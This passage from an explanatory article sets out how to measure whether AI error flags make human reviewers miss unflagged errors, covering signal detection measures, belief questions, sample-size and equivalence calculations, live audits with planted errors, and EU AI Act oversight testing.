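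*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a similar reaction in an AI reviewer. When told the true error rate, it checked more as errors became more common, though the paper cautions that this isn't direct evidence about people. A memo full of planted errors could therefore hide neglect that would appear in normal work. Testing at realistic rates takes more reading, since a reviewer has to read 500 claims to meet ten errors if only 2% are wrong. A team that can't do that much reading for the whole test could run a smaller second test at the normal rate and see whether catch rates drop.

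### Overlooking an error or letting it pass

Reviewers may overlook an unflagged error, or notice something odd and let it pass. To separate the two, the team also needs to count false alarms, meaning objections to unflagged claims that are correct. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, combines the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people overseeing AI, and Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

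discrimination = Z(H) − Z(F)

reluctance = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of wrong claims the reviewer objects to, and F is the share of correct claims she objects to. Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(5%) is about −1.64. The table shows different ways the same fall from 50% to 40% can happen.

| What happens to unflagged claims | Wrong claims objected to | Correct claims objected to | Discrimination | Reluctance |
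|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Flags make reviewers more reluctant | 40% | 2.9% | 1.64 | 1.08 |
| Flags make reviewers less discriminating | 40% | 8.2% | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Flags make reviewers skip a fifth of the text | 40% | 4% | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The last row shows how these numbers can mislead. Reviewers who skip some claims and read the rest as carefully as before appear both worse at telling correct claims from errors and more reluctant to report errors. To tell skipping from a real change of standard, the team needs a log of which sources reviewers opened and, ideally, what they read.

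Another reason to score false alarms, according to Peh and colleagues, is that counting only caught errors rewards people for objecting to everything. They place true but surprising statements beside the errors. They also correct for small numbers, because Z is infinite at 0% and 100%. The correction adds half to the number of errors caught and one to the total number of errors, so a reviewer who catches all four errors gets 4.5/5, or 90%.

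A team that measures only accuracy could miss a change in how much evidence reviewers need before reaching a judgment. In Benk and Miller's experiment, 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Recommendations from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy or to how well people distinguished sets with the theme from sets without it, but people who received them needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. People who explored the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation needed about as much evidence as people working alone.

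### Measuring belief separately

Greater reluctance can be rational, as Alberdi and colleagues argued. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives that the best strategy for someone using an alarm is to require more evidence of a problem when it has not sounded. In the running example, the odds that a claim is correct rise from 9 to 1 before flagging to about 20 to 1 if it is unflagged. If the reviewer in the first row of the table had the right standard for the stakes, and her doubts are independent of the tool's, her catch rate for unflagged errors should ideally fall to about 31%, so a fall to 40% would be smaller than the flags justify.

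The catch rate therefore shows whether flags lead reviewers to miss more unflagged errors, but the team has to measure belief to learn whether over-trust is the reason. It can ask reviewers in the flags group, "Out of 100 claims without a highlight, how many do you think are wrong?" and compare their answers with the true share, 4 out of 85, or 4.7%. An answer well below that, such as "one," shows over-trust. The team should ask after the review, since asking earlier could prompt people to check more.

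The group without flags estimates the error rate of the whole memo. Suppose their average answer is 6%, but the true rate is 10%. They already trust the model too much, and flags of this quality should lower a 6% estimate to about 2.8% for unflagged claims. If the group with flags answers 1%, the flags have added to the over-trust. The test memo has to contain errors at about the normal rate, or the team must tell reviewers that it doesn't. Otherwise, reviewers could give a low answer because the tool they normally use does make few errors.

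General trust questionnaires can't replace this question. In the medical study by Villavicencio and colleagues, two of the displays changed people's behaviour without significantly changing how confident they said they were in the AI's answers.

### How many reviewers the test needs

Small tests can miss substantial harm. For a comparison between two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false positive, the usual approximation is:

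judgements per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates the team wants to distinguish, and a judgement is one reviewer's chance to catch one error. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40%, the team needs 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 judgements per group.

This assumes that the judgements are independent, but a careful reviewer tends to catch more errors than a careless one, so judgements by the same reviewer are correlated. If each reviewer is given m unflagged errors and the correlation is r, the team must multiply the number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With four errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3. The team then needs about 500 judgements per group instead of 385, which takes 125 reviewers per group, or 375 for all three groups. The table gives the number of reviewers per group for other cases,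 rounded to the nearest five.

| Fall in catch rate | 4 errors each, r = 0.1 | 4 errors each, r = 0.2 | 8 errors each, r = 0.1 | 8 errors each, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 40% | 125 | 155 | 80 | 115 |
| 50% to 45% | 510 | 625 | 330 | 470 |
| 30% to 24% | 280 | 340 | 180 | 255 |

The last row matters because reviewers often catch far fewer than half of the errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors. A fall from 30% to 24% cuts the catch rate by a fifth, as does a fall from 50% to 40%, but the first takes more than twice as many reviewers to detect. A team can run a small pilot to measure its own catch rate and roughly estimate the correlation.

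Most published experiments on marked text are much smaller than this. Villavicencio and colleagues planned their study to detect a correlation of 0.2 and had 48 people per group, each of whom saw four wrong answers. A test of that size would reliably detect only a fall from 50% to about 32%. Sarti and colleagues had six translators per display, and Vertanen and Kristensson had 16 people in their dictation experiment. Li and Aral had more than 800 people in each of the groups with and without highlights, enough to detect a five-point fall, but they asked people to rate whole answers.

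A team also needs to recruit extra people to allow for exclusions. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded 83 of their 275 recruits for failing screening or attention checks. At that rate, a team would need about 540 recruits to end up with 375.

The team needs fewer reviewers if each one works both with and without flags, on different documents. Differences between careful and careless people largely cancel out, so about 87 reviewers in total could be enough to detect the fall from 50% to 40%, instead of 250 in two groups. This assumes a correlation of 0.1, four unflagged errors in each condition, and flags that affect everyone about equally. The team should randomise the order, as Becker and colleagues did, but a reviewer who has just used flags may still read the next document differently.

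The team should test many different errors. If every reviewer sees the same four, the result may depend on something peculiar to those four, and adding reviewers won't fix that. The team should then analyse the results with a mixed-effects model, which allows for some reviewers being more careful and some errors being harder to catch. Villavicencio and colleagues used this kind of model to allow for differences among their participants and questions.

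### Supporting a claim of no harm

A test can find no significant difference because it was too small, so that result alone doesn't show that a team's flags are safe. To support that claim, the team has to state in advance the largest difference it would consider negligible, called the margin, and then show that the true difference probably lies within it. In an equivalence test at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval has to fall inside the margin.

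Suppose 125 reviewers per group catch 50% of unflagged errors without flags and 48% with them. The 90% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about four. This result supports the claim that flags change the catch rate by no more than ten points, but not that they change it by no more than five.

The margin should depend on how much harm the extra missed errors would do. If 40 of every 100 errors go unflagged, a five-point fall in the catch rate for those errors lets two more through. Showing that the catch rates differ by less than five points in either direction takes about 555 reviewers per group. This assumes that there is truly no difference, that each reviewer sees four unflagged errors, and that a reviewer's results on those errors have a correlation of 0.1. A team that only wants to rule out a fall of five points or more needs about 400 reviewers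 per group.

Some researchers use a Bayes factor instead, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. In one experiment, Becker and colleagues used it to test whether their extra displays changed how long students searched before deciding that no target was present. The data were 6.6 times as likely under "no difference" as under the alternative. That is evidence for no difference, but the figure depends on which effect sizes the alternative treats as plausible, so a team would have to state those in advance too.

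### Checking a live system

After launch, the team can audit unflagged text. Software picks unflagged claims at random from the original drafts, and an auditor checks each against its sources without seeing what the reviewer did. The team then checks whether the reviewer corrected the errors the auditor found. In the running example, an auditor who checked 300 claims would find about 14 errors, which would put the error rate of unflagged claims between about 3% and 8%.

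The catch rate is much harder to estimate precisely this way. If reviewers had corrected six of the 14 errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 71%. A team would have to audit more than 8,000 claims to collect 385 errors.

Finding no errors in a small audit is also weak evidence that the error rate is low. After n clean checks, the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Peh and colleagues use this kind of bound to show that five clean runs rule out only rates above 45%. Sixty clean checks rule out rates above 5%, and about 300 rule out rates above 1%.

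A team can get an answer sooner by planting errors, and airports already use the same idea. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. Security officers get frequent feedback on whether they spotted them. At many airports, officers who find too few must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

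Officers at the airport in the study found 88% of the inserted threats, but this may overstate how well they find real ones. When 51 officers rated a sample of the images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for those in bags. A team planting errors in text could run a similar check by asking colleagues to guess which errors are planted.

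The team also has to vary the kinds of error it plants. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, students searched for two letters. When all the extra displays contained one of the letters, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. If a team plants only wrong dates, its reviewers may get better at catching wrong dates but still miss false relations, and the monitoring figures will then overstate how well they catch errors overall. The software must also restore the correct text before anyone sends the document out.

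The catch rate in live use can fall for reasons other than the flags, such as busier staff or subtler model errors. Hiding the flags on a small random share of documents, perhaps one in 20, would give the team a permanent comparison group. Reviewers lose the help of the flags on those documents, so this suits work where a missed error is easy to correct later.

The EU's AI Act may give some companies a reason to run such tests, because it requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including overseers who stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance checks to range from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether overseers detect wrong outputs. A company could satisfy a checklist by warning its staff about over-trust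 without knowing whether they catch any more errors. Experiments cost much more and may not carry over to other settings, so the paper suggests using them where a checklist gives no clear answer. It leaves open how often to repeat them. Peh and colleagues rerun their checks whenever the model changes, and a team should do the same with its flags, because a new model or detector changes which errors go unflagged.
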